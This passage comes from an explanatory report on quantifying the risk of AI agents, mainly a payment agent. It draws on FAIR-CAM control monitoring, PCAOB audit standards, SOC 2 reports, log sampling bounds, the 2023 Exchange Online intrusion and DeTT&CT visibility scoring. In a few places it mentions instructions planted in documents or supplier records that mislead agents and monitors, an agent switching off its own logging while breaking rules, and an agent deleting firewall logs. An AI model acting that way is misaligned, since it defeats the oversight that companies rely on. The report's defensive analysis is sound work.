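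The reviewer should first list the ways the agent could cause a loss and check how many would leave a usable record. This takes more work than counting log entries, and the weight given to each one will be rough if the agent has never had an incident. Rough weights are still better than treating each of 10,000 routine payments as an equally good reason for confidence.

### A broken check that nobody notices

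In every calculation so far, the permission check stops 80% of harmful attempts, but real controls can break. FAIR-CAM has a separate group of functions, called variance management, that keep other controls working. One is control monitoring, which is measured by how long it takes someone to notice that a control's condition has changed.

Assume that the permission check breaks four times a year, stops nothing while broken, and works again as soon as somebody finds the fault. If that takes 2 days, the check is out of action for 8 days a year. With ten attempts spread evenly over the year, the number that get through is

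10 × (8/365 × 100% + 357/365 × 20%) ≈ 2.2

If finding the fault takes 45 days, the check is broken for 180 days a year and about 5.9 harmful payments get through. A company that tests the check every 90 days would find a fault after 45 days on average. The FAIR Institute calculates the same delay this way in a web firewall example. Testing every four days would reduce the average to two days.

The FAIR Institute's own formula gives a slightly different answer. For a control that either works fully or not at all, it calculates reliability as (1 − F/365)^D, where F is the number of failures a year and D is the number of days each one lasts. Four failures of 45 days give a reliability of 61%, and about 5.1 harmful payments get through instead of 5.9. The formula in effect allows failures to overlap, so some occur while the check is already broken. If the company has counted four separate breakdowns,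 the simple sum is the better choice. When each failure lasts 2 days, the two methods agree to one decimal place.

FAIR-CAM also bases how often a control should be monitored on how much risk its failure would add. For the payment agent, each day without the permission check costs about €1,300 in expected losses if visibility is 90%, and about €3,400 if it is 30%, so poor visibility of payments is a reason to test the permission check more often.

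Faults do not always take longer to find when agent logs are missing. The company could send a forbidden test payment every morning and see whether the check blocks it, without reading the logs. FAIR-CAM lists audits, scans and penetration tests among the ways to monitor controls. A reviewer should use the 45-day figure only if the company would have discovered the fault through the agent's records.

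### Three separate effects

Visibility enters FAIR-CAM in three places: detecting losses, monitoring controls and informing decisions. Detection changes how much each harmful payment costs, and control monitoring changes how many get through. Goyal, Sanna and Tucker (2025), in *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management*, draw the same line when they assign detection and response to the size of a loss rather than its frequency. The two effects multiply, as the payment agent's yearly losses show:

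| | Broken check found in 2 days | Broken check found in 45 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% visibility of payments | €128,000 | €350,000 |
| 30% visibility of payments | €333,000 | €909,000 |

If staff use the same log to spot bad payments and to notice that the check has failed, one logging fault might move the agent from the top left of this table to the bottom right. The fault then lowers the score twice without double counting, because some of the extra loss comes from additional payments and some from payments that run for longer. Adding a penalty on top of the €909,000, for example, would count the same euros twice.

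Mixing the effects into one grade can also make the grade misleading. The FAIR Institute criticises the common practice of combining all the scores under "detection" in NIST's cybersecurity framework. That category includes both finding malicious code, which reveals an attack, and running vulnerability scans, which reveal weaknesses in the defences. A company that is good at one and bad at the other gets an average grade that doesn't accurately describe its performance at either.

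The benefit of visibility to decisions is harder to score. FAIR-CAM lists logs among the sources of data about threats and measures such data by how likely they are to be accurate. The benefit counts only once somebody acts on the data, and the FAIR Institute acknowledges that evidence about the value of decision support is hard to find. It suggests changing something and measuring how the controls that depend on it change over time.

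*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) puts observability in a governance term separate from operational risk. In its financial-services example, operational risk dominates over a window of 0.75 seconds, and the governance term becomes material only over longer windows. That pattern depends on the example's parameters, but a separate term suits an effect that doesn't change current losses but makes later decisions worse. It is also easier to defend than lowering the score of a permission check that works well.

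### When controls fail together

These calculations treat each failure as independent and assume that repairs are immediate. *Control Physiology*, a 2026 paper, relaxes both assumptions in the first agent-based model of FAIR-CAM. Its agents are eight types of simulated actors, not AI agents. In the simulation, controls drift out of configuration, monitoring systems can also degrade, and repairs share a limited budget. The researchers simulated a ransomware attack on a hospital 1,000 times and traced the causes of every loss.

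Control effectiveness in the simulation differed by about 17% from the result of the FAIR-CAM formula. Outside changes that affected several controls at once caused the gap, which grew in proportion to how often they occurred. The gap disappeared when controls degraded only through the organisation's own drift.

A 17% error in effectiveness can produce a much larger error in residual risk. If the payment agent's permission check stopped 17% fewer attempts than expected, its effectiveness would be 66% instead of 80%, and 3.4 harmful payments a year would get through instead of 2. The company would lose nearly 70% more. Shared shocks are realistic for AI agents, because a new way of planting instructions in documents might fool both the agent and an automated monitor built on a similar model.

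The repair budget mattered even more. Expected losses were about 2.8 times as high once the budget fell below a threshold between 5 and 10 engineer-hours a month, because faults piled up faster than staff could fix them. In the payment example, if staff find each fault in 2 days but the repair waits another 20 days in a queue, 3.9 harmful payments get through instead of 2.2. A reviewer who gives credit for finding faults quickly should also ask how long repairs take.

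The simulation also produced cascades, in which one degraded monitoring system let faults build up unnoticed in every control it covered. The paper argues that all three patterns follow from the structure of FAIR-CAM and should appear in other settings. That is plausible, but the 17% and the factor of 2.8 come from one simulated hospital, so copying them into a scheme for scoring agents would be a mistake.

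### Payments that nobody can take back

Detection saves money in the payment example only because the loss builds up over 100 hours. If a harmful payment costs €200,000 the moment it leaves the bank and nobody can recover it, reviewing records every two hours saves nothing on that payment. The yearly loss is €400,000 whether visibility is 90% or 30%.

This limits what monitoring can do, and scoring visibility as part of control effectiveness handles the limit correctly by giving the monitoring no credit. A fixed penalty for missing logs would still reward the owner for adding logs that couldn't have stopped the loss. The reviewer still needs to check whether visibility could help in other ways.

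One option is for the bank to review payments before sending them. If it holds every payment for three hours, staff who review the queue every two hours and need one hour to act can cancel any payment they recognise as harmful. With 90% visibility and 80% recognition, the expected loss per attempt that reaches the queue falls from €200,000 to €56,000. However, this delays every legitimate payment by three hours.

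Visibility can also reveal a broken permission check. At €200,000 a payment, finding the fault in 2 days instead of 45 reduces the yearly loss from about €1.19 million to €435,000, even if nobody catches a harmful payment in progress. A reviewer who looked only at detection would miss this saving.

Catching the first payment may prevent the next ones too. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for agents. Part of the study covered 35 malicious instructions, each planted in a shared resource and encountered in at least 20 runs by agents working on different tasks. On average, an instruction produced the same external effect in 84% of those runs, and the lowest rate for any instruction was 48%.

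If ten payment agents read the same poisoned supplier record, one a day, and each harmful payment is an irreversible €20,000, the 84% average implies a loss of about €168,000. Removing the record after the first payment limits the loss to €20,000. But if all ten agents read the record within a minute, the payments will be made before anyone can check them. The 84% figure also comes from deliberate attacks in benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how often agents repeat one another's honest mistakes.

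### Agents with no other controls

Scoring visibility as part of how well controls work appears to fail for an agent with no controls. Control effectiveness is already 0%, so missing logs can't lower it. Two uncontrolled agents, one logged and one not, could get the same score.

An agent with a log and one without should score the same only if nobody uses the log. In that case, the payment agent without its permission check loses €2 million a year with or without the log. If staff monitor the log with 90% visibility and review it every two hours, the loss falls to about €589,000, an effectiveness of 71%. The monitored agent then scores better because monitoring counts as a control.

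Scoring visibility as part of how well controls work requires the reviewer to calculate inherent risk as if nobody were watching the agent. Many people will instead picture the agent in its usual setting and assume that someone in accounts would notice a large theft within a day. That assumption already includes some monitoring, so a reviewer who then adds monitoring as a control counts it twice and gets a risk score that is too low.

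Scoring visibility as part of how well controls work still doesn't address uncertainty about inherent risk, because lowering the score for controls doesn't correct the €2 million figure if it is wrong. The scheme must also include a rule for what to assume when evidence is missing.

### Inputs that are often guesses

Someone has to supply the values for a formula that uses visibility, recognition and event velocity, even if it looks more scientific than a 15-point penalty. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that even extensions of FAIR with more flexible statistics rely on scenario-specific inputs that may be unavailable or hard to validate.

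The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* shows how easily estimates of control effectiveness can go wrong. Its example is an agent that scans 500 vendors a day and emails them about security problems. One scan in 200 goes wrong, which would mean 2.5 bad emails a day, but the article gives the figure as 2.5 a week. It then estimates that having a person approve each email and resetting the agent's working context would cut the yearly loss from $12 million to less than $50,000. This would make the two controls more than 99.5% effective together, but the article offers no evidence of how often a busy person would approve a bad draft.

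Reviewers also have to make judgements before they assign any numbers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) acknowledges that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly map different controls and find different hazards. Two reviewers could likewise disagree about which of an agent's safeguards depend on its logs. The paper defends such methods because they make judgements auditable, even though they don't eliminate them, and the same defence works for folded-in scoring. A colleague can challenge the claim that staff recognise 80% of harmful payments, and a test can prove it wrong. It is much harder to say what evidence would show that a penalty should have been 12 points instead of 15.

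A scoring scheme can use expert estimates if it accounts for their uncertainty. Jones, in *Effectively Leveraging Data in FAIR Analyses*, says that trained experts can estimate well, but that companies should rely on them as little as possible because of bias. The FAIR Institute recommends wider ranges when the data are poor, as long as they are still narrow enough to inform a decision. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) suggests drawing control effectiveness at random from its estimated distribution in each run of a simulation, because a single best guess leaves out the uncertainty. It also suggests letting effectiveness decay over time, which would stop a company from relying on a two-year-old test.

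A small company can do a simpler version by hand. If the payment agent's visibility is between 30% and 90% and recognition is between 50% and 90%, the expected yearly loss with reviews every two hours is between €82,000 and €341,000. If a director must approve any agent with an expected loss above €50,000, this agent needs approval even at the low end of the range, so better estimates would not change who has to approve it. If the limit is €200,000, whether it needs approval depends on the estimates used, and the company should measure visibility and recognition before it settles the score.

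## Scoring controls that nobody can verify

A company that has never tested a control still has to enter a figure for how effective it is. Financial auditors have a long-established way of handling this problem, because they start each audit without knowing whether the company's own checks work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies, including what an auditor must assume about a control when evidence is missing.

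### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. PCAOB's *AS 1101* breaks it into inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. Inherent risk has its usual meaning, applied to serious errors in the accounts. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls won't prevent or catch the error in time, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests will miss it. In PCAOB's *AS 2315* the relationship is a product, which simplifies to:

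audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Detection risk concerns only the auditor, who checks the results later. If the client's accounts staff review the payment agent's log every two hours, their chance of missing a forged invoice belongs in control risk, because they are part of the company's defences.

Control risk therefore corresponds to 1 − control effectiveness, and inherent risk times control risk has the same form as residual risk. For example, a permission check that stops 80% of harmful payments corresponds to a control risk of 20%. The main difference is that auditors work with the chance of a serious error, whereas risk in the payment example is measured in money.

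Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%. If the company's controls would catch about half of all serious errors, control risk is 50%, and the auditor can accept a detection risk of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5), or 10%. If control risk is 100%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of only 5%.

An auditor has to do more work to reach a lower detection risk. The last column of this table assumes that 1% of all payments are wrong and shows how many randomly chosen payments the auditor would have to examine to keep the chance of missing the problem within the limit.

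| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Payments to examine |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50% | 69 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 179 |
| 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 100% | 5% | 299 |

An auditor who can't rely on the controls at all therefore examines more than four times as many payments as one who has good evidence that they work. The PCAOB cautions that the model leaves out some factors that affect these risks, though some auditors find it useful for planning.

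### No credit without evidence

PCAOB's *AS 2301* requires auditors to set control risk at the maximum if the necessary controls are missing or ineffective, or if the auditor lacks enough evidence to support a lower figure. A scoring scheme that followed this rule would give both broken and unverified controls an effectiveness of 0%. Similarly, AIVSS by default gives no credit for safeguards that the assessor can't demonstrate.

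This rule is harsh for the payment agent. If nobody can show that the permission check works, the reviewer enters 0% instead of 80%, and the expected loss rises from €400,000 to €2 million a year, even if the check is working perfectly.

Even when logs are missing, there may be other evidence that a control works. The PCAOB ranks the ways to test a control by how much they usually prove, from least to most: asking staff about it, watching them carry it out, inspecting documents, and performing the control again independently. Asking is never enough by itself, so an owner's assurance that the permission check works earns no credit. A blocked test payment is much better evidence and doesn't depend on the agent's logs.

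The evidence also has to cover the whole period for which the auditor relies on the control. A test in January is weak evidence about a check that somebody may have reconfigured in March. PCAOB's *AS 2201* allows an auditor who has tested a fully automated control before to rely on it again without repeating the test, after confirming that it hasn't changed, provided the company keeps good control over program changes and access. A permission check written in ordinary code could qualify, but an alert that depends on a language model probably couldn't if the vendor can update the model without notice.

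A year without losses isn't enough evidence either. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. The payment agent's check might have stopped ten forged invoices that year, or nobody might have sent any.

Missing records can also count against a control that somebody did test. Suppose a person has to approve every large payment, and an auditor samples 60 of them and will tolerate a failure rate of 5%. AS 2315 gives an example in which no failures in 60 would be acceptable, but two or more might be too many. If two of the sampled payments have no record of approval, the auditor should ordinarily count both as failures. The control could then lose its credit even though, as the PCAOB acknowledges, a payment with no evidence of approval may still be properly authorised.

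### When direct testing fails too

An auditor who sets control risk at the maximum tests the accounts more heavily. For the payment agent, a reviewer would compare individual payments with invoices and delivery notes, or ask suppliers what they received. The reviewer should choose those payments from the bank statement, not from the agent's log. The PCAOB points out that a sample of recorded items can't reveal items left out of the records.

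Direct tests can also be impossible. The PCAOB warns that when important information exists only in electronic form, its value as evidence usually depends on controls over its accuracy and completeness. This clearly applies to an agent that writes the only account of its own decisions. A reviewer would need evidence that the agent can't alter or skip entries before giving the log much weight.

Under PCAOB's *AS 2810*, auditors who lack evidence should look for more. If they still can't reach a conclusion on the accounts as a whole, they must either qualify their opinion or give none. A qualified opinion means the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of a problem the auditor describes. An auditor who gives no opinion issues a "disclaimer" and explains why. PCAOB's *AS 3105* bases the choice on how large and widespread the effects could be. Its model disclaimer is for a company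 that never counted its inventory and whose records don't allow any other test.

The reason for the gap also matters. If the client significantly restricts what the auditor can examine, the auditor should ordinarily give no opinion. The PCAOB also treats evidence lost through a company's retention policy differently from facts that can't be known yet. By the same reasoning, a reviewer shouldn't mark an agent down because nobody knows how many forged invoices will arrive next year, but can reasonably expect a record of the payments the agent made last year.

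Auditors may not use a disclaimer to avoid reporting an error they have found. Audits of a company's controls under AS 2201 also separate known problems from limits on what the auditor could check. A serious weakness leads to an adverse opinion, meaning that the controls are not effective, while a restriction on the auditor's work leads to a disclaimer or the auditor's withdrawal. If the auditor found a serious weakness before the restriction ended the work, the disclaimer must describe it.

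Auditors thus count missing evidence toward control risk, and report it separately only when the gap is severe and further work can't close it. This is mostly the second reviewer's method. The separate report is very different from the first reviewer's 15 points, because it is a written statement that adds nothing to any risk figure. A scoring scheme could copy it by giving no score to an agent whose inherent risk nobody can check.

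Auditors may count a gap twice in one case. The PCAOB says missing electronic evidence can affect the assessment of fraud risk if its absence is inconsistent with the company's retention practices. The same missing file can then raise both control risk and the suspected risk of fraud. Counting it twice is reasonable when the gap suggests that someone removed the records, as with the software-update agent that cleaned up the firewall logs on an insider's instructions. If the company never switched logging on, the gap is not evidence of concealment, and the reviewer should count it once.

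### How a SOC 2 report records a monitoring failure

A company that buys an agent as a service often can't test the vendor's controls itself, so it may rely on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor compares a service provider's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) calls for providers to monitor their systems for anomalies that point to malicious acts, natural disasters or errors. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year.

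A vendor might promise to review its security alerts every week, and an auditor who checks 20 weeks might find no record of a review in three of them. A Type 2 report would list the control, the test and the three missing weeks, which auditors call an exception. The vendor can add an explanation, and the auditor then decides whether the controls met the criteria despite the exception. Nobody strictly fails the examination, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination?* explains, but the auditor can qualify the opinion if controls did not operate effectively.

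Auditors who note exceptions often still give a favorable opinion. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026) covers a year of operating a software platform for designing materials. The auditor noted exceptions but concluded that the controls operated effectively "in all material respects". QuesTek responded to the exceptions in a separate section, on which the auditor gave no opinion. A reviewer who records only that a vendor "has a SOC 2" would therefore miss any monitoring failures, which appear in the test results.

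According to the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance, common logging problems in these examinations include incomplete coverage, gaps in retention, alerts that nobody reviewed on schedule, and reviews that staff carried out informally and didn't document. An undocumented review may count as the same kind of exception as one that never took place.

An audit report can also leave out the vendor's suppliers. QuesTek runs its platform on Amazon and Microsoft servers, and its auditor didn't examine either company's controls. The auditor's opinion holds only if those controls work. A vendor that builds an agent on another company's language model could leave the model provider out of its audit in the same way. The buyer would then have no evidence about monitoring at the provider, which may be the only party able to see some of the agent's activity.

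METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) applies this kind of examination to AI infrastructure. It covers the platform on which METR, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, evaluates AI models and agents. METR describes the platform as having full audit logging, and the auditor found the controls suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. Because this is a Type 1 report, it doesn't cover whether the logging worked, on that date or any other. By the PCAOB's standard, good design alone wouldn't justify any credit for the control.

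SOC 2 auditors can also disclaim an opinion because of a scope limitation, and the AICPA's guide includes an *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* for this case. Some details of these examinations may change, since the AICPA proposed revisions to its attestation standards in February and March 2026 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, 2026).

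### What a clean log can prove

Whether evidence is "sufficient" is a matter of judgement, but the number of actions reviewed limits what a clean log can support. If a fraction p of an agent's actions break a rule, the chance that n randomly chosen actions contain no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A reviewer who finds no violations in such a sample can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

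Auditors' sampling tables give the same answers. In McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, the limit when a sample has no deviations is 2.0% for 150 items, 1.5% for 200 and 1.0% for 300. The PCAOB's sample of 60 items with no deviations, which supports a limit of 5%, is also consistent with these figures.

If a company logged all 3,000 of an agent's actions and a reviewer finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%. If it logged a random 10% of them and the reviewer finds no violations in those 300, the bound is 1%. If it logged none, there is no bound, and every action could have been a violation. Losing 90% of the log makes the evidence ten times weaker in this sense, but that doesn't mean the agent is ten times more dangerous.

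With a complete log, the reviewer already knows that those 3,000 actions contained no violations. The 0.1% bound is on the agent's underlying violation rate, which matters because the score is about what the agent will do next. The bound applies to future actions only if the agent and its work stay much the same, so a new model or new tools weaken the evidence. Only actions that somebody examined count toward n, so if the company logs all 3,000 but a reviewer reads only 60, the bound is 5%.

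The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation in the sample. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every document and still overlook an error. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of violations, the bound becomes 3/(0.8 × n), which raises it from 1% to 1.25% for 300 actions.

It matters much more whether the gaps in the log are random. Suppose the log covers 2,700 of the 3,000 actions and shows no violations. If the gaps are random, the bound is 0.11%. But if the missing 300 actions all went through a separate bank portal, the log provides no evidence about them, and all 300 could be violations. The bound is then 0.9 × 0.11% + 10%, or about 10.1%, roughly ninety times as high. An agent that can switch off its own logging creates the same problem, since it may do so when it breaks a rule.

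Even a perfect log proves little about rare harm. If two of the payment agent's 10,000 payments a year are harmful, the rate is 0.02%. To support a bound that low, the reviewer would need complete records of 15,000 payments without a violation, which would take eighteen months to collect. A clean log of 3,000 payments supports only a bound of 0.1%, or ten harmful payments a year. At €200,000 each, the loss would be €2 million, the same as with no controls.

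Testing the permission check directly takes far less effort. If the reviewer sends it 14 forbidden payments and it blocks every one, the same reasoning supports an effectiveness of at least 80%, because a weaker check would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The test payments have to resemble real attempts, which is difficult if attackers keep changing their methods. But 14 realistic tests provide better evidence about this control than a year of uneventful logs. This is a good practical reason why the PCAOB insists on direct tests.

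### Treating "unknown" as "bad"

If unverified controls get no credit, an agent whose permission check failed its tests scores the same as an agent whose check nobody has tested. Both get an effectiveness of 0% and an expected loss of €2 million. The company should repair the failed check and test the other one, but it can't tell from the score which action an agent needs. The €2 million is also a poor forecast for the untested agent, because most permission checks presumably stop something.

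The PCAOB regards rating control risk too high mainly as a loss of efficiency. The auditor does more direct testing than necessary but still reaches a sound opinion. Rating it too low is worse, because the auditor may then miss a serious error.

This defence depends on the extra testing. An auditor who sets control risk at the maximum uses that figure to decide how much more testing to do. In many agent scoring schemes, the score is final and nobody does further testing to correct it. A company that gives no credit to 50 untested agents will have 50 alarming scores, and its directors may well start ignoring them or spend the monitoring budget on the wrong agents.

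A better reply is to keep the caution but record a range. For the permission check, the table uses the 95% limits at each end, based on 14 test payments. It also uses the loss that would follow with no monitoring.

| Evidence | Control effectiveness | Loss per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| No tests | 0% to 100% | €0 to €2.0 million |
| Blocked 0 of 14 | 0% to 19% | €1.6 million to €2.0 million |
| Blocked 11 of 14 | 53% to 94% | €0.1 million to €0.9 million |
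| Blocked 14 of 14 | 81% to 100% | €0 to €0.4 million |

The untested check and the failed one have the same worst case, but their ranges show that the first is unknown and the second is bad. A confidence grade beside the score would show this difference with less arithmetic.

If the approval limit falls inside the range, the company still has to choose which end to use. Choosing the high end gives the untested check no credit, as the PCAOB's rule does. That seems fair when the owner could send 14 test payments in an afternoon. It is harder to defend when a vendor won't allow tests, because the owner can't fix the problem. Even then, the company has no evidence that the agent is safe to approve.

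The PCAOB has a sensible rule for limiting this problem when supporting documents are missing. Auditors don't need to examine the affected items if counting them all as wrong wouldn't change their conclusion. A reviewer can test an unverified control the same way, by setting its effectiveness to 0% and checking whether the decision changes. For an agent that only summarises public documents, the decision often stays the same, and the company can then leave that control untested.

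## Measuring visibility with security monitoring data

So far, the payment agent's figures for visibility, recognition and response time have all been invented. A company could measure many of them in its security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch its systems for attacks and faults.

A SOC copies records from many systems into a searchable store. Detection rules check the records and raise an alert when something looks wrong. An analyst decides whether the alert deserves attention and, if so, looks for related records to work out what happened. If the activity is harmful, somebody has to cancel the payment, lock the account or switch off the agent.

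A log can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a logging guide that separates near-real-time monitoring from reconstructing events after a break-in. According to Zorz (2026) in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a fully connected log can still fail in an incident because it arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

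The table lists what a SOC can measure at each step, using the payment agent.

| Step | Measure | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Coverage | Share of payment routes that send records |
| Collecting | Completeness | Share of records with every field an investigator needs |
| Collecting | Integrity | Share of payments on the bank statement with a matching, unaltered log entry |
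| Collecting | Delay | Time from a payment to a searchable record |
| Alerting | Detection rate | Share of harmful test payments that raise an alert |
| Alerting | False alarm rate | Share of legitimate payments that raise one |
| Investigating | Time to detect | Time from a harmful payment to its discovery |
| Responding | Time to contain | Time from discovery until the harm stops |

Teams often get completeness and coverage wrong without noticing. Mitropoulos (2026), in *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, recalls an analyst who spent hours searching a web proxy's logs for file hashes, which those logs don't contain, so they were incomplete for that search. In a case of missing coverage, a client in Germany complained that his team had missed some activity, but the client had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems.

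Delays in records reaching staff are also easy to overlook and can be expensive. If staff review records every two hours and need an hour to stop a payment, a harmful payment that they recognise costs €4,000. If its record takes 24 hours to reach them, the payment runs for 26 hours and costs €52,000, even though coverage and completeness are unchanged.

### What an agent's log must hold

Measuring visibility into agents owes much to Chan and colleagues, who assessed three ways of gaining it: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They wanted monitoring and logs to cover an agent's use of outside tools, its interactions with other agents, and effects that are delayed or spread out. They also distinguished visibility from explainability, or understanding why a system produced a particular output, whereas AIVSS's Opacity factor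 mixes the two.

To investigate a bad payment, a company would need a log with at least the following:

- every tool call, with its details, result and time, including calls that failed
- which agent acted, in which version, for whom, and with what permission
- the invoices, emails and supplier records the agent read before it acted
- who approved the payment, and what they saw when they approved it
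- which other agent, if any, requested the payment, with a shared reference number that links the two agents' records

Ordinary business software doesn't record much of this because its designers expected its users to be people. Suppose the agent logs in to the bank as Maria, an accounts clerk. The bank's log will show that Maria paid a supplier, but not whether she did it herself, the agent did it on her instructions, or the agent followed instructions hidden in a forged invoice. The accounting system may record that a supplier's bank details changed but not which email prompted the change. If a second agent makes the payment, its session has a new number, and an investigator has to guess which request led to the payment.

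The links between agents matter for measuring risk as well as investigating it. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of agents in which the second continued from the files the first had left. Both agents broke the rules in four times as many runs as they would have if their failures were independent. A company that logs each agent separately and cannot match the records could therefore badly underestimate how often they fail together.

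### What a partial log cannot settle

A log can cover every run and still lack a field needed for a decision. Zhao and colleagues studied a company that wants to add a stricter gate to an agent it already uses. A monitoring model gives each tool call a risk score, and the gate ends the run at the first score above a threshold. The company hopes to learn from old logs how much harm the gate would have prevented.

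Suppose a past run had four steps and the gate would have stopped it at the third. The gate would have prevented a harmful payment at the fourth step but not at the second. If the log records only that the run made a harmful payment, and not at which step, the company has to assume the gate would have come too late.

In an experiment with 300 runs of a coding agent, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that would still cause harm under the gate was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step and 15.9% when it did not. In a replication, the limits were 5.1% and 11.1%.

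Collecting more runs doesn't make up for a log that omits when harm occurred. In the auditors' sampling calculation, a clean sample ten times as large lowers the upper limit on violations to a tenth, but without the timing of harm, 3,000 runs leave as much doubt about each harmful run as 300 do. A reviewer should therefore judge a log's completeness by whether it supports the decisions that depend on it, not by how many of its fields contain data.

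A log of normal operation can't show how an agent will respond to a new control. If a new permission check refuses a payment of €50,000, the agent might give up, ask a person, or try two payments of €25,000. The old log contains no refusals, so it doesn't show which. Zhao and colleagues tested this with gates that refuse a risky call and let the agent try again. From a log of 7,200 runs, they could establish only that one such gate would leave harm in between 10% and 45% of runs, too wide a range to tell whether it met a limit of 25%. They then restored the agent's files to the point just before each refusal and reran only what followed. The reruns gave an estimate of 15.8%, close to the 16.5% found in a live test.

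These numbers come from one family of models in test environments, with agents that were not trying to evade oversight, so the gaps may be much larger or smaller elsewhere. But the missing field is a problem with any model. A company that expects to change its controls should decide what to log and which states to save before it needs that data.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital tokens that prove who a user is, so the mail system treated them as legitimate users. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major cyber incidents, describes the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

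The US State Department was the first victim to notice. It paid for a premium licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records mailbox access. Its SOC had used this log to work out which applications normally read its mailboxes, and had written a rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi" internally, to flag departures from that pattern. Staff noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but State investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

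The Commerce Department had no such licence and learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft a week later.

| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest access reported | 13 June | 6 June |
| Discovery | 15 June, by its own SOC | 23 June, from Microsoft |
| Time to detect | 2 days | 17 days |

Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had taken its data on 21 June, but logs later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for Commerce after the discovery, but the log covered only new events because nobody had collected the earlier ones. A company that plans to turn on full logging when something goes wrong would have the same problem.

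Detection didn't immediately stop the hackers, who still had access to State's mailboxes on 20 June. The key they were using belonged to Microsoft, so State could not cancel it. Microsoft invalidated it on 24 June, nine days after State first noticed the anomalies. A customer using a vendor's agent may also be unable to stop it, so a reviewer should find out who can and how long that takes.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that buying the premium log would not have been enough. Few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and smaller ones would have struggled to do so. State's alerts drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. Few, if any, other victims had the log, so the case can't show how much of the detection was due to the log and how much to State's alert rule. It does suggest that the log was necessary for this kind of detection. When CISA recreated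 the attack, it judged that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

The hackers' user names looked valid, but their application IDs, which identify the software that opened the mailbox, exposed them. CISA told other agencies to look for irregular application IDs. These IDs are also useful for monitoring agents that work under a person's account. If the payment agent has to use Maria's account, the company may still be able to tell its actions from hers by making the agent's software identify itself. The Board also recommended that cloud providers link all the tokens that come from one login and show the links in customers' logs, which would make it easier to follow one request through several systems.

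Microsoft also had gaps in its logs and could not establish how or when the hackers had stolen the key. Nine months after the discovery, it was still investigating 46 hypotheses. The Board urged cloud providers to include basic access logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

### DeTT&CT's separate scores

Security teams already have a tool for scoring what they can see separately from what they would catch. Marcus Bakker's *DeTT&CT* describes the tool, which he and Ruben Bouman built at the Dutch bank Rabobank. A team scores itself on each entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use.

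DeTT&CT's *How to use the framework* defines visibility as having enough data, of sufficient quality, to see traces of a technique. The team builds detection on top of visibility, usually as rules that raise alerts. Visibility scores run from 0 to 4, and detection scores run from −1, meaning no detection, to 5. Each data source also gets scores for how many devices it covers, whether it has the necessary fields, how promptly it arrives, how consistent it is and how long the team keeps it. In an example from Mitropoulos, a company with 2,000 machines receives records from only 50 of them, and its visibility score should reflect that limited coverage.

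A company could use the same approach for the payment agent, replacing the catalogue of attacks with a list of ways the agent could lose money. The scores below are invented.

| Way to lose money | Visibility | Detection | Next step |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Forged invoice from a regular supplier | 4 | 1 | Write a better rule |
| Payment to a new account through the bank portal | 0 | −1 | Collect the portal's logs |
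| Paying the same invoice twice | 3 | 4 | Keep testing the rule |

Security teams need an analyst to fix the first problem and a data connection to fix the second. According to NVISO's *DeTT&CT* (2022), they can use the tool to find both kinds of gap quickly.

DeTT&CT can generate rough visibility scores by counting how many of the recommended data sources a team has, but users are supposed to correct the scores by hand. A team might have one of three recommended sources for a technique, and that one might be useless without the other two. Monitoring AI agents has the same problem, since a complete list of payments is little help in detecting forged invoices if nobody kept the invoices.

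The scores are also ranks, not percentages, so they shouldn't be used in a formula for control effectiveness. Timescale's *Visibility and Data Sources* takes the fraction of the fields needed by a team's rules that appear in the logs and converts it to DeTT&CT's scale. A source with 51% of the fields gets the same score, 3, as one with 99%, so a company that wants to calculate expected losses should keep the original fraction.

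### Logging tiers in the US government

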